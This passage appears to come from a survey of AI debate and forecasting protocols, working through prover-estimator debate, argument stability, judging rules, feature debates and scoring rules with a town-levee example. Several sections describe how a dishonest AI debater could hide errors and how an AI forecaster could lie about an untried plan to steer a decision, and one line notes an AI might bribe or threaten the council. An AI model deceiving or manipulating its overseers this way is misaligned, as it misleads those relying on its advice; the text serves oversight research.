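In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed Bob's role. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, now gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks a claim where she thinks his probability is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and they continue the debate on that claim. If she can't find an error in his probabilities, Bob wins.

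In the budget example, Bob can give each item a 99% chance of staying within its allowance. If exactly one item is wrong and nobody can tell which, 99% is the correct probability for every item, so Alice has no grounds to challenge any of them. These probabilities are also consistent with a budget that is certain to fail, so Bob no longer has to find the mistake and Alice gains nothing by hiding it. In general, Bob can produce probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the true ones, using not much more computation than she does.

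But Bob can do the same to an honest Alice. Suppose all 100 allowances are correct and Bob still says 99%. To win, Alice would have to show that the right number is 100%, and the error may be too small for her to show. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for the honest prover only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims can't greatly affect the truth of the main one.

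A reserve fund would make the argument stable. If the job stays within budget as long as at least 80 of the 100 items stay within their allowances, Bob can dispute the conclusion only by suggesting that 21 or more will go over. His probabilities that items stay within their allowances must then average 79% or less. If the true probability for every item is 100%, Alice can point to an item where Bob is off by at least 21 percentage points.

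The stability condition applies to the probability of each claim separately and requires no assumptions about how the claims relate to each other. An early version of the paper instead used conditional probabilities (the probability of one claim given others), which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrected the error.

If an argument is unstable, an honest Bob can still defeat a false claim, but an honest Alice may lose when defending a true one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety. That makes sense if the judge can decline to use an answer. But when a town debates a plan, rejecting it is also a choice, and the town may be worse off if it rejects a sound plan because supporters couldn't give a stable argument for it.

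### A stronger guarantee, and its cost

The prover-estimator result has two other weaknesses. Its guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, so it can fail on some of them. Bob's winning strategy also depends on Alice's, so she has to choose hers first. Li and colleagues remove both weaknesses for the same class of problems. Under their rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question.

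Alice splits her claim into smaller ones and says whether each is true. A rule agreed beforehand, such as majority vote, combines the smaller answers. Bob then checks whether Alice's argument is too sensitive to mistakes. If it is, she loses immediately. If not, he picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities that depend on how the argument fits together, and they repeat the process on that claim. A person judges the final claim.

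Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. It is the smallest total weight that can be assigned to the smaller claims so that every group of claims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1. When every claim counts equally, as in these examples, ρ is the number of answers that support the conclusion divided by the number that would have to be wrong to overturn it.

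| Conclusion | Alice's answers | Wrong answers needed to overturn it | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most of 99 papers support a theory | 66 support it | 17 | 3.9 |
| Most of 99 papers support a theory | 50 support it | 1 | 50 |
| At least 80 of 100 items stay within their allowances | All 100 do | 21 | 4.8 |
| All 100 items stay within their allowances | All 100 do | 1 | 100 |

If Alice's conclusion is false, Bob has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false claim. He needs to know how the argument fits together, but not which claims are false. If the claims have to be split further, he must pick a false claim at each level, so with d levels his chance is at least 1 in ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64, and about 190 repetitions would give him a 95% chance of catching her. If each claim splits into 99, checking every branch would take 970,299 human judgements. Random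 picks save almost nothing over checking every branch when every part has to be true.

Better rules can't avoid the need for this many human judgements. Li and colleagues prove that if an argument has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, the number of human judgements needed to check it reliably must grow at least in proportion to ρ^d. This holds even when Bob is honest, helps the judge, and can see the whole argument. The result is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, which can manage with a single judgement because the debaters work through the entire tree. That usually takes too long. The limit also assumes that human judgement is a black box and that the questions at the ends of the branches are all different.

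Robustness also matters when there is no opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies proofs from a single AI system, partly because, according to its abstract, it may not be realistic to have two equally able debaters, one of them truthful. One of its results requires the computation to give the same answer even if a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. The other instead requires the judgements to follow a simple algebraic pattern, and it is hard to imagine a person's views on a plan doing so.

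### Are forecasts about plans stable?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that stability is a natural requirement when human judgement is imprecise, since people should distrust an argument that depends on getting many vague claims exactly right. That seems fair, but arguments for plans are often like this. For example, a bridge opens on time only if the design, permits, steel and crane are all ready.

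How much this matters depends on how much slack the plan has. For example, the construction job could have a deadline that allows no late stages or one that allows up to four.

| Chance that each stage is on time | Job meets the deadline with no spare time | Job meets the deadline with room for four late stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.88 | 8% | 92% |
| 0.90 | 12% | 96% |
| 0.92 | 19% | 98% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 99.7% |
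| 0.98 | 67% | More than 99.9% |

No forecaster can be sure whether a building stage has a 95% or a 98% chance of finishing on time. Under the tight deadline, the job will probably be late if the figure is 95% and on time if it is 98%. Under the looser deadline, the difference hardly matters. A debate could therefore give a reliable answer about the looser deadline, even though it would fail on the tight one for the same work.

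The calculations in the table assume that delays are independent, but on a real job they often have a common cause. If one wet spring causes every delay, all 20 stages could finish on time 90% of the time. If different stages tend to be delayed in different years, the chance could be close to zero, even though each stage still has a 90% chance of finishing on time. The 2023 protocol can account for this because Alice states each probability given what has happened so far, and the weather can be one of the steps. A stable argument in the later sense must hold without any assumption about common causes, so it needs more slack than the table suggests.

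Risks that are small each year but last a long time are another hard case. A 1% annual chance of disaster adds up to 26% over thirty years, and a 3% annual chance adds up to 60%. The claim that nothing will go wrong in thirty years requires that nothing go wrong in any of them, so it has the same form as the job with no spare time. Honest forecasters may easily disagree by two percentage points about the annual risk, and that difference could change what a town should do.

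Training on these rules might also affect which plans the systems propose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect Alice to learn to pick a stable argument when she has one. If she can also choose the plan, she has a reason to prefer plans with reserves and spare time, because she can defend them. That would often be an improvement, but it would be a disadvantage when the best available plan is delicate, such as an evacuation that works only if every bus arrives.

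Even with stability, the proofs also assume that the judge gets the last step right. In Li and colleagues' protocol, that step is a yes-or-no question put to a person. For a forecast, the question might be whether a certain contractor has less than a 10% chance of finishing late. A well-built argument can tolerate a few wrong answers to questions like this, but if people are too optimistic about contractors in general, most of the answers will be wrong in the same direction and that tolerance won't help.

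Comparisons between plans can also be unstable, because a tiny change in one forecast can reverse the ranking of two plans that are almost equally good. This usually does little harm, since the chosen plan is only slightly worse. It is more serious when the plans look equal only because a rare disaster under one of them offsets many small benefits. A small error in the estimated probability of that disaster can then hide a large difference between the plans.

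## Models of a judge who must pick one of two courses of action

A town council usually hears from two sides, each with its own plan and selection of evidence, and has to pick one of the plans. Game theorists often model this by assuming that each side can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. A supporter of levees can omit a levee that failed, but can't invent a town where one held, because the council could call the town and ask.

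A fact that hurts one plan helps the other, so one of the two opposed sides will want to reveal it, but can do so only if it has the fact. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) describes a model by Shin (1998) in which either side may be uninformed. If Bob shows the council nothing about past buyouts, he may have found nothing or he may be hiding one that went badly, and Alice may not have found it either. The judge therefore gets two biased pieces of information, and Shin asks when one unbiased piece would be better.

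### A rule announced in advance

Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, ask how the judge should decide between two agents who each argue for a different course of action and only want to win. The judge does not know which of several scenarios is real, but knows how likely each one is, what each agent could show in it, and how good each action would be in it. Before the debate, the judge announces a rule that gives each agent's chance of winning for every pair of arguments they might make. The agents then choose their arguments at the same time, and either may stay silent.

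The model also covers debates with several turns. Each "argument" is then a complete strategy for answering whatever the opponent might say, so there are many more possible arguments.

The error of a rule is what the judge loses on average by not always picking the better action:

error = the sum, over all scenarios s, of P(s) × d(s) × w(s).

Here P(s) is the probability of the scenario, d(s) is how much better the better action is, and w(s) is the chance that the worse action wins when both agents play as well as they can. Suppose the levee and the buyout are equally likely to be the better plan. If the levee is better, it saves ten more lives, and the buyout wins 20% of the time. If the buyout is better, it saves two more lives, and the levee wins half the time. The error is 0.5 × 10 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 2 × 0.5, or 1.5 lives.

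For most of their results, Heckett and Conitzer set d(s) to 1 and assume that each agent is equally likely to be the one who should win. The error is then the probability that the wrong agent wins.

### Thirty-two cases against eight

In the main example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage coincided with higher or lower productivity. The politician knows of 200 historical periods, such as Japan from 1960 to 1980, and believes that 40 of them included an increase. Of those 40, 32 support one side and 8 support the other, but the politician does not know which side has the 32.

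Suppose a politician must decide whether to raise the minimum wage. There are 40 cases to study, but the politician only has time to check eight. Two economists know all 40. One wants a higher minimum wage and the other does not, and each submits four cases to the politician. An economist who submits a false example loses immediately.

Both economists can find four genuine examples, so the politician learns nothing from the examples alone. The politician can learn more by asking for something harder to find. Heckett and Conitzer suggest favouring countries with seven letters in their names. The length of a name has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with more examples is more likely to have one from such a country. If one country in ten had a seven-letter name, an economist with 32 examples would have a match about 97% of the time, and one with eight examples about 57%.

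A random ranking uses the same idea. The politician publishes a shuffled list of everything the economists might submit, and whoever submits the higher-ranked item wins. Each economist therefore submits the highest-ranked item available to them. If the stronger side has m items to choose from and the weaker side has n, the weaker side wins with probability n/(m + n).

| Each economist submits | Choices for the side with 32 cases | Choices for the side with 8 cases | Chance that the weaker side wins |
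| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One case | 32 | 8 | 8/40 = 20% |
| A set of four cases | 35,960 | 70 | 70/36,030 = 0.19% |

The stronger side has four times as many cases but 514 times as many sets of four. This helps only if each set has its own random rank. If the politician ranked single cases and scored each set by its best member, the weaker side would still win 20% of the time.

### What the debaters know about each other

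The ranking works even if neither economist knows what the other could submit. If each knows the other's cases, the politician can do better still:

1. The politician goes through every set of four that each economist might submit and highlights it with a probability of 0.45%.
2. For every pair of highlighted sets, one from each economist, the politician flips a coin to decide which would win, and publishes the results.
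3. A highlighted set beats one that is not highlighted. If neither economist submits a highlighted set, a coin toss decides.

On average, the stronger side has about 162 highlighted sets and the weaker side has 0.3. Most of the time the weaker side has none and loses. If the weaker side has one, the stronger side needs only one set that beats it. If the weaker side has several, the stronger side looks for a set that beats them all, so it needs to know which sets the weaker side has. Heckett and Conitzer prove that some rule of this sort picks the right side at least 99.99% of the time in the wage example.

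They also prove more general bounds in terms of r, the number of arguments the stronger side has for each one the weaker side has. When both sides know what the other could argue, the best rule's error falls faster than any fixed power of 1/r. When each side knows only its own arguments, a ranking keeps the error to at most 1/(r + 1), and in some games no rule can get it below 1/(2r). With r = 100, the ranking is wrong at most about 1% of the time, and even the best rule may be wrong 0.5% of the time. Two AI debaters copied from the same model might know each other's evidence well enough for the first bound to apply, but probably not if each has searched different records.

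Without shared knowledge, extra evidence can hurt the side that deserves to win. Suppose the weaker side holds rock, paper or scissors, and the stronger side holds only the one that beats it. A judge who follows the usual rules of the game never makes a mistake. If the stronger side receives all three, it no longer knows which one to play, and the judge will pick the wrong side at least one time in six under any decision rule.

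Heckett and Conitzer show that deciding whether a debate has a rule that never makes a mistake is NP-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check, and no known method solves all of them quickly. Checking a given rule's error takes a reasonable amount of time relative to the size of the game's description, but that description can be enormous. In the wage example, the table of results has about 65 million rows and as many columns. A low-error rule is easier to find, since the politician can draw one at random, but how to write such rules compactly remains an open question.

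The judge must also stick to the announced rule. The guarantee no longer applies if the politician ignores the ranking because the losing economist's four examples were more striking. People rarely judge debates by looking up a random number, so these results describe how much a judge could learn from what the two sides can show, and do not predict how human judges will behave.

### When the better plan has fewer cases

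The ranking ignores what the cases are about and identifies only the side with more evidence, which is useful only if that side is also right. The general model allows the better action to have less evidence supporting it, but these low error rates occur only when the better side has more arguments. This seems reasonable in the wage example, because both economists draw on the same 40 increases and the politician wants to know what effect most of them had.

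In the town's case, the debate may favor the worse plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 other towns raised a levee and 32 were satisfied ten years later, while ten towns bought out their residents and eight were satisfied. The buyout satisfied 80% of the towns that tried it, and the levee 40%. But if Alice and Bob may submit only successes of their own plans, Alice has 32 cases for the levee and Bob has eight for the buyout. The levee wins 80% of the time when they submit one case each and 99.8% when they submit four. Asking for sets of four, which made the politician's answer more reliable, makes the wrong answer more likely to win here.

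The council could also let them submit failures of the other plan. Two buyouts and 48 levees went badly, so Alice would then have 34 cases and Bob 56. With sets of four, the ranking picks the buyout about 89% of the time. The verdict can therefore depend on what the council accepts as a case, which it has to decide before hearing any evidence.

Favouring the side with fewer cases would not work either, because a side with 32 cases can withhold 24 and look like a side with 8. If the judge can't tell the sides apart in any other way and the better side always has fewer cases, no rule based on the cases shown can do better than picking at random.

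### Feature debates

Kovařík and Carey model a judge who considers the content of the arguments. In their feature debates, the world is a long list of numbers between 0 and 1, called features, and the answer to the question is another number between 0 and 1 that depends on them. For the town, this could be the probability that the levee is the better plan. The debaters know every feature. Each states an answer, and then they take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. They choose which features to reveal but may not lie about them, because Kovařík and Carey assume that the opponent would point out a lie and the judge would check and punish it.

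The judge starts with accurate probabilities for what the world might be like and updates them correctly. If the judge ends at 0.7 after Alice answered 0.8 and Bob answered 0.4, Alice was off by 0.1 and Bob by 0.3. Alice scores the difference, 0.2, and Bob scores −0.2.

Truth wins if the answer depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal them all alone. This guarantee can fail completely with one more feature. Kovařík and Carey construct a question that depends on N + 1 features, for which the debate gives 0 when the truth is 1. For another of their questions, both debaters do best by answering one half, although the truth is always 0 or 1.

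Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose a plan works only if all ten of its permits are valid, and each debater can reveal five facts. The judge thinks each permit has a 50% chance of being valid. Alice reveals that five permits are valid, and Bob talks about other things. The judge then gives the plan about a 3% chance of working, even if all ten permits are valid.

A judge can also keep changing sides until the debate ends. If the question is whether an odd number of switches are on, each newly revealed switch that is on reverses the answer. A judge who expects almost all switches to be off will be nearly certain after every turn but change sides on the next one, so the last debater to speak may win even if they are wrong.

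Stalling is probably more common in arguments about plans. If Bob says the levee contractor has gone bankrupt, Alice has to spend a turn explaining that another firm has agreed to take over. The judge would have given the same answer if neither had mentioned the contractor, since the problem and the solution cancel out. With enough objections like this, Bob can keep Alice from making her case before the debate ends.

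Kovařík and Carey suggest detecting such failures by comparing the debate's outcome when Alice speaks first with its outcome when Bob does. If the order makes a large difference, the outcome is probably far from the truth.

### Many weak reasons against a few strong ones

Kovařík and Carey also model debates over independent reasons for and against an answer, and measure each reason by how much it raises or lowers the judge's log-odds. If the judge thinks the levee is better with probability p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50%. Each debater does best to reveal the strongest reasons on their own side.

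Suppose the council is undecided. It could learn of 32 towns where a levee held, each adding 0.1 to the log-odds for the levee, and eight towns where a levee broke, each subtracting 0.3. If it heard about all 40, it would give the levee a 69% chance of being better. The debate may end somewhere else:

| Statements by each debater | Total for the levee | Total for the buyout | Judge's probability that the levee is better |
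| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 31% |
| 8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 17% |
| 16 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 31% |
| 24 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 50% |
| 32 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 69% |

Until Bob runs out of broken levees to mention, a longer debate makes the council's answer worse. After that, he can only say irrelevant things. Swapping the speaking order would not reveal the problem, because order has no effect when the evidence is independent.

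The random ranking would do well here, since the levee is better and has more cases. But if each broken levee subtracted 0.5 instead of 0.3, the buyout would be the better choice, and the ranking of sets of four would still pick the levee 99.8% of the time because it doesn't depend on how much each case matters. A feature debate with four statements each would correctly favour the buyout, though a debate that short doesn't reflect how many cases there are.

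The council could partly correct for this. If it knows that the debaters reveal their strongest evidence first and that 32 cases remain, it can tell that those cases might reverse the result. Kovařík and Carey's judge instead treats the evidence as if nobody had chosen it strategically.

Short debates work better when a few considerations matter much more than the rest. In another version of the model, each statement reveals only one binary digit of a feature, and each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before it. With N statements per debater, the error is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L measures how sensitive the answer is to the features and the brackets mean rounding down. With 16 statements each, this bound is L/16. Someone still has to know which considerations matter most, which for a town depends partly on values.

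### Learning what the judge accepts

Heckett and Conitzer's agents read the rule before they argue, and the debaters in a feature debate know how the judge will update, but AI systems in training have to work out from verdicts what persuades the judge. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues study this problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026). In each round, Alice proposes one of two answers, she and Bob argue about it, and the judge accepts or rejects it. Nobody tells the debaters which answer was correct. Each wrong proposal by Alice counts as a mistake, and the debaters try to minimize mistakes over many rounds.

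In this model, the correct answer is the one that can win before this judge against every possible reply. If the judge's standard favours the plan with more success stories, debaters who always recommend that plan are always correct by this definition.

Previous theories usually had each debater minimise losses. Lechner and colleagues propose minimising regret instead, which means counting only the losses that a debater who knew the judge's standard could have avoided. Alice could have avoided all of hers, since a correct answer with the right arguments always wins. Bob can't avoid losing when Alice gives such an answer and arguments, so those losses do not count towards his regret.

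Their main bound takes a few lines to prove. Let T be the number of rounds and U the number in which Alice gives the correct answer with arguments that nobody could refute. All her mistakes happen in the other rounds, so she makes at most T − U. Exactly one debater loses each round, so T is Alice's losses plus Bob's losses. Subtracting U from both sides gives

mistakes ≤ Alice's losses + (Bob's losses − U) = Alice's regret + Bob's regret.

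If Alice loses 10 of 200 rounds, and Bob loses 190 but could have avoided only 5 of those losses, Alice made at most 15 mistakes.

Minimising losses gives no such guarantee, because Lechner and colleagues judge each strategy by its worst case. In Bob's worst case, Alice always has an irrefutable argument, so he loses every round whatever he does. By this standard, all his strategies are equally good, including helping her win when she is wrong.

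They give an example, adapted here to the levee. In every round, Alice recommends the levee or the buyout and cites one of two surveys. If she cites one, the judge picks the correct plan whatever Bob says, and if she cites the other, the judge picks whichever plan Bob names. Alice starts with a random combination of plan and survey, keeps it as long as she wins, and tries a new one when she loses.

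If Bob always names the plan Alice recommended, she has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong plan and the weak survey. If she does, she wins every round and never learns that she is wrong, so on average she makes at least 50 mistakes in 200 rounds. If Bob always names the other plan, he has no regret. Alice then loses with every combination of plan and survey except the correct one, and she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

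The problem in this example arises because minimising worst-case losses gives Bob no reason to prefer the useful strategy. If he wanted to win as often as possible, he would never agree with Alice, because disagreeing wins at least as many rounds whatever she does. The result is therefore less of a concern for ordinary debate training.

Minimising worst-case regret can also lead to avoidable mistakes. Lechner and colleagues describe a set of questions where debaters who do this may be wrong in half of all rounds, while two debaters who cooperate to learn the answers make at most one mistake. On most of the questions, the answer is obvious but Alice has to guess which argument will hold up, so she can't avoid high worst-case regret. On one other question, the judge reveals the answer whatever anyone argues. Cooperative debaters remember that answer, but Alice can keep guessing at random forever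 and still minimise her worst-case regret.

Lechner and colleagues suggest that training cooperative systems deserves more attention. But their cooperative debaters both have the goal of finding the correct answer, and debate training exists largely because nobody knows how to ensure that an AI system has this goal.

Mistaken verdicts make learning much harder, even for debaters who cooperate. In one example, the judge's verdict is correct for three of the four possible pairs of arguments. Cooperative debaters who argue at random and go with the majority of past verdicts then make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many rounds they play. But if the judge also gives the wrong answer in a third of the rounds regardless of the arguments, only 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of the verdicts are correct, so the verdicts give no information about which answer is correct. Over 300 rounds, an average of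 100 such faulty verdicts leads to about 150 mistakes, whatever strategy the debaters use.

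## Rewarding debaters by what happens after the choice

If a judge's mistakes can spoil training, one alternative is to reward debaters according to what happens after the decision instead of who won the argument. Alice forecasts how likely each plan is to work, the town carries out one of them, and her reward depends on how close her forecast was to the outcome. The judge no longer has to recognise a good argument, but the town needs a reward rule under which Alice does best by reporting what she believes.

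### Paying for accuracy

Economists call such a rule a proper scoring rule. As *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) defines it, the rule is strictly proper if every report other than the forecaster's true belief does worse on average. A common example is the Brier score, from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no event, the forecaster's loss is

(forecast − outcome)²,

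where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.6 costs Alice 0.16 if the plan works and 0.36 if it fails. If the true probability is q and she reports p, her expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is zero only if she reports q. The remainder, q(1 − q), measures how unpredictable the event is. It is largest for a fair coin toss and zero when the outcome is certain. A weather forecaster can't change it, because rain doesn't depend on the forecast.

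### A lie that no outcome exposes

A forecaster who advises on a decision can change which event she has to predict. Suppose the town must choose between raising its levee, which works with probability 0.6, and patching it, which works with probability 0.1. Alice knows both numbers, and the judge chooses the plan with the higher forecast. If she is honest, the town raises the levee and her expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If she reports 0.05 for raising and 0.1 for patching, the town patches the levee and her expected loss falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

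The patch usually fails, as Alice forecast, so her record looks excellent. Her false number was about the levee that the town didn't raise, so no outcome will show that it was wrong.

Othman and Sandholm described this problem in 2010. They proved that if the decision-maker always takes the plan that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike, including the Brier score, can make a single forecaster reliably honest.

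Decision markets have a related problem. In Robin Hanson's original design, traders bet on what would follow from each possible action, and the market cancels bets on actions that nobody takes. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager hiring one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%. A trader agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. She can make money only by correcting the forecast for A, and that bet counts only if the manager hires A. So she pushes the forecast for B below 70%, and the manager hires A, the worse developer. In this case she steers the manager towards the option she has extra information about, whether or not it is the predictable one.

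### Choosing at random now and then

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to give every plan some chance of selection and to divide the forecaster's score by the probability of choosing the plan that the town carried out. Suppose the town follows the higher forecast 95% of the time and carries out the other plan 5% of the time. It tests a forecast for the unpopular plan one time in twenty, but that test counts twenty times as much. On average, Alice's loss is the same as if the town had tried both plans. If she is honest, her loss is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. If she lies about raising the levee, it is 0.54 + 0.09 = 0.63, because her forecast is badly wrong whenever the town raises it.

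The reweighting is essential because without it, the lie would still cut her expected loss from 0.23 to 0.11, even though the town chooses at random.

Chen and colleagues prove that a market of this kind can make honesty strictly best only if every available action has some chance of being chosen. In the example, this lowers the town's chance of a working levee only slightly, from 60% to 57.5%. But if the options included tearing the levee down, the town would occasionally have to do that too. The payments grow without limit as the chance shrinks. If the most the town could owe its forecasters before reweighting is $10,000 and its budget is $200,000, it must give each plan at least a 5% chance. Lowering that to 1% would require a budget of $1 million. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) adds that small probabilities make the forecasters' rewards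 vary wildly.

The decision maker might also refuse to follow a random draw that picks the worse option. Chen and colleagues admit that a manager who knowingly hires the slower developer because of a random draw is "simply not credible". If Alice expects the town to back out, she can safely lie again.

### Paying in shares of the result

A town that wants to always choose the best plan can instead give Alice a stake in the result. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome, knowing that the decision-maker will follow the recommendation. They show that, in this setting, every payment rule that makes honesty optimal amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project.

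For example, the town could offer Alice up to 100 shares that each pay $1 if the plan works. The first share costs one cent, the next two cents, and so on. If she recommends raising the levee, each share is worth 60 cents to her, so she stops buying at 60 shares. She spends $18.30 and expects to receive $36, a profit of $17.70. If she recommends the patch, she stops at ten shares and expects a profit of 45 cents. She therefore recommends the better plan, and the town can infer how likely she thinks it is to work from the number of shares she buys.

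Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a rule of this kind can reward honesty only about the expected value of the recommended plan. They also let the expert predict what the decision-maker will observe before choosing, since the choice of plan can't affect that. If the town also paid Alice for predicting the repair bill accurately, she would have a reason to recommend a plan with a predictable repair bill. So she has no incentive to tell the town whether a plan that saves ten lives on average is certain to save ten, or saves twenty half the time and none otherwise.

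The town must also give the outcome a numerical score. Hudson (2024) objects in *Joint Scoring Rules* that people often can't specify what they value, and that an outcome might change what they want or whether they can report it honestly. An AI system rewarded according to the town's satisfaction could try to bribe or threaten the council. But the council only has to rate the one outcome it gets, which may be easier than comparing forecasts of everything that might happen under each plan.

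When there are several experts, Oesterheld and Conitzer find that no expert can be allowed to profit from the project's failure, at least when each might hold any kind of private information. Zero-sum debate conflicts with this requirement, because if Alice earns more when the levee works, Bob must earn less, so he profits if it fails.

### Adding a second forecaster

Hudson keeps the zero-sum payment but makes it depend on accuracy instead of the town's gain. Alice and Bob each forecast the outcome of every plan, and each receives their own accuracy score minus the other's. With more than two forecasters, each receives their own score minus the others' average. An easily predicted plan helps Alice no more than it helps Bob, so she gains nothing by steering the town towards one.

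The judge also has to follow a suitable decision rule. Under Hudson's main rule, which is optimistic, the judge believes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each plan and then picks the plan that looks best. With the same levee as before, the Brier losses are as follows.

| Alice's forecasts (raise, patch) | Bob's forecasts (raise, patch) | Plan chosen | Alice's expected loss | Bob's expected loss | Alice's expected payment |
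| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.1 | Raise | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.05, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.1 | Raise | 0.54 | 0.24 | −0.30 |
| 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.1 | Patch | 0.45 | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| 0.05, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.1 | Patch | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

In the last row, both forecasters give the better plan too low a forecast, and neither loses any reward for it. This is not an equilibrium, because Bob could instead report 0.6 for raising the levee, which would make the town raise it and earn him 0.30 at Alice's expense. His move depends on the judge being optimistic and believing the higher forecast. If the judge believed the lower one, Alice could block the levee alone, and nobody would test her claim.

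Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the judge takes the action they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities, and both forecasters give honest forecasts for that action. The judge doesn't need to choose at random or have a formula for their own values. Any rule that achieves this and treats all outcomes alike and both forecasters alike must be zero-sum. Forecasts for the rejected action may still be wrong. A judge who is willing to choose at random among the better options can get honest forecasts for all of those without ever risking the terrible ones.

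The town can handle a long list of plans by asking for forecasts on each half of the list, keeping the better half and repeating. This takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 plans. The plans have to be specific, because if an option is just "raise the levee", a forecaster may still influence how high the town builds it.

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. Hudson deliberately let the forecasting model learn from its influence on the choice during training. A model rewarded only for its own accuracy became very good at predicting the outcome of whichever action the simulated decision-maker took, but its forecasts across all actions got worse and the decision-maker's results levelled off. With the zero-sum reward, both the forecasts across all actions and the decision-maker's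 results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in a model that had already learned it. In every version, the competing forecasts came from a single network, sometimes with random parts switched off to make them differ, so the experiment provides little information about rivals who have seen different evidence.

These forecasters don't argue with each other, but Hudson suggests a way to add debate in adiscussion under *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a forum post on the work. A forecast covering thousands of possible outcomes is too large for a person to read, so two debaters could propose ways of grouping the outcomes until finer groups would no longer change the decision. The forecast would be the ground truth for that debate, and a debater could mislead only by choosing which parts of it to show. Hudson would use separate systems for forecasting and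 debating.

### When the forecasters know different things

Hudson's proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, and the forum post openly discusses what happens otherwise. Suppose the judge averages the two forecasts, which is also safe for two equally informed forecasters if the judge's preferences meet a standard consistency condition. If Bob knows nothing and says 0.5 for both plans, his loss is 0.25 whatever happens. If Alice is honest, the town raises the levee and she earns 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01. If she reports 0.05 for raising, the averages are 0.275 for raising and 0.30 for patching, so the town patches the levee and she earns 0.16. Because Bob's loss is constant, Alice has the same incentive to manipulate the town as she would if she were the only forecaster.

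Hudson spent much of the project looking for a rule that would work with private information and now doubts that one exists. Part of the difficulty is that the choice itself carries information. If the town will raise the levee only when Bob has seen a favourable soil survey, Alice's best forecast of what happens if the town raises it already assumes a favourable survey.

Using two copies of one model largely avoids this, but each copy must treat the other's forecast as fixed. If a copy expects the other to tell the same lies it does, it also expects a reward of zero whatever it says, so it has no reason to be honest. If a forecaster has a separate incentive to get the levee built, a small reward for accuracy may not stop it from lying. Chen and colleagues exclude such outside incentives from their model.

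Over many decisions, a town might at least learn which of two advisers knows more. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, asks when that is possible, using the example of a government that acts and an opposition that says what it would have done. The public sees only the results of the government's choices. One side knows everything the other knows and more, and each cares only about convincing the public that it is better informed.

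If both sides name an action at the same time, a simple test identifies the better-informed side. With two possible actions, the government gains points equal to the benefit of its action if the opposition named the same one, and loses that many points if the opposition named the other. In the long run, the sign of the average score shows which side is better informed. But if one side answers after hearing the other, as debaters usually do, no test that averages scores this way works in general.

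The test that works also gives the government a reason to choose badly. Suppose everyone knows that raising the levee is worth 9 and patching it is worth 1. The government wants to match the opposition's choice and the opposition wants to differ, so in equilibrium the government raises the levee only 10% of the time. Babichenko proves that with two actions and simultaneous choices, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed side and guarantee more than half of the attainable benefit, and tossing a coin already gives half. Other kinds of test can do much better if the public accepts some chance of picking the wrong side.

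### Shared mistakes and slow outcomes

Copies of one model will often make the same mistakes. Suppose neither Alice nor Bob knows about a layer of peat under the bank, and both give the raised levee a 60% chance when the true chance is 20%. Their losses are equal, so their payments are zero, just as if they had both been right. Their raw Brier losses would average 0.32 instead of the 0.24 they expected, and over many such projects the town could notice. Zero-sum payments don't reflect this shared error because they subtract one debater's loss from the other's. They do reward Alice if she finds the peat and Bob doesn't, but no payment rule helps if neither can find it.

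Even a real difference in skill takes many outcomes to show. If each plan has a 60% chance of success, and Alice says 60% while Bob says 50%, her average advantage is 0.01 per plan, but the result of any single plan shifts her score relative to his by about ten times as much. She would need about 380 completed plans to have a 98% chance of being ahead. If the question is whether a levee will hold for thirty years, the town will have replaced both systems long before the first reward is due.

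The town could score something that happens sooner, such as how far the new bank settles in its first year, but a forecaster can be right about that and wrong about the flood. Developers could also train forecasters on decisions with quick results and hope that their honesty carries over to decisions with slow ones. Hudson suggests adding practice cases in which a forecast influences a simple artificial decision-maker, but warns that a model might learn to be honest only in cases like those. A third option is for a panel to rate the plan today, as raters can settle a disputed step in doubly-efficient debate. This would avoid the delay, but the reward would depend on what the panel believes about the levee, which a debater can change by arguing.

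## What honesty means when values decide the winner

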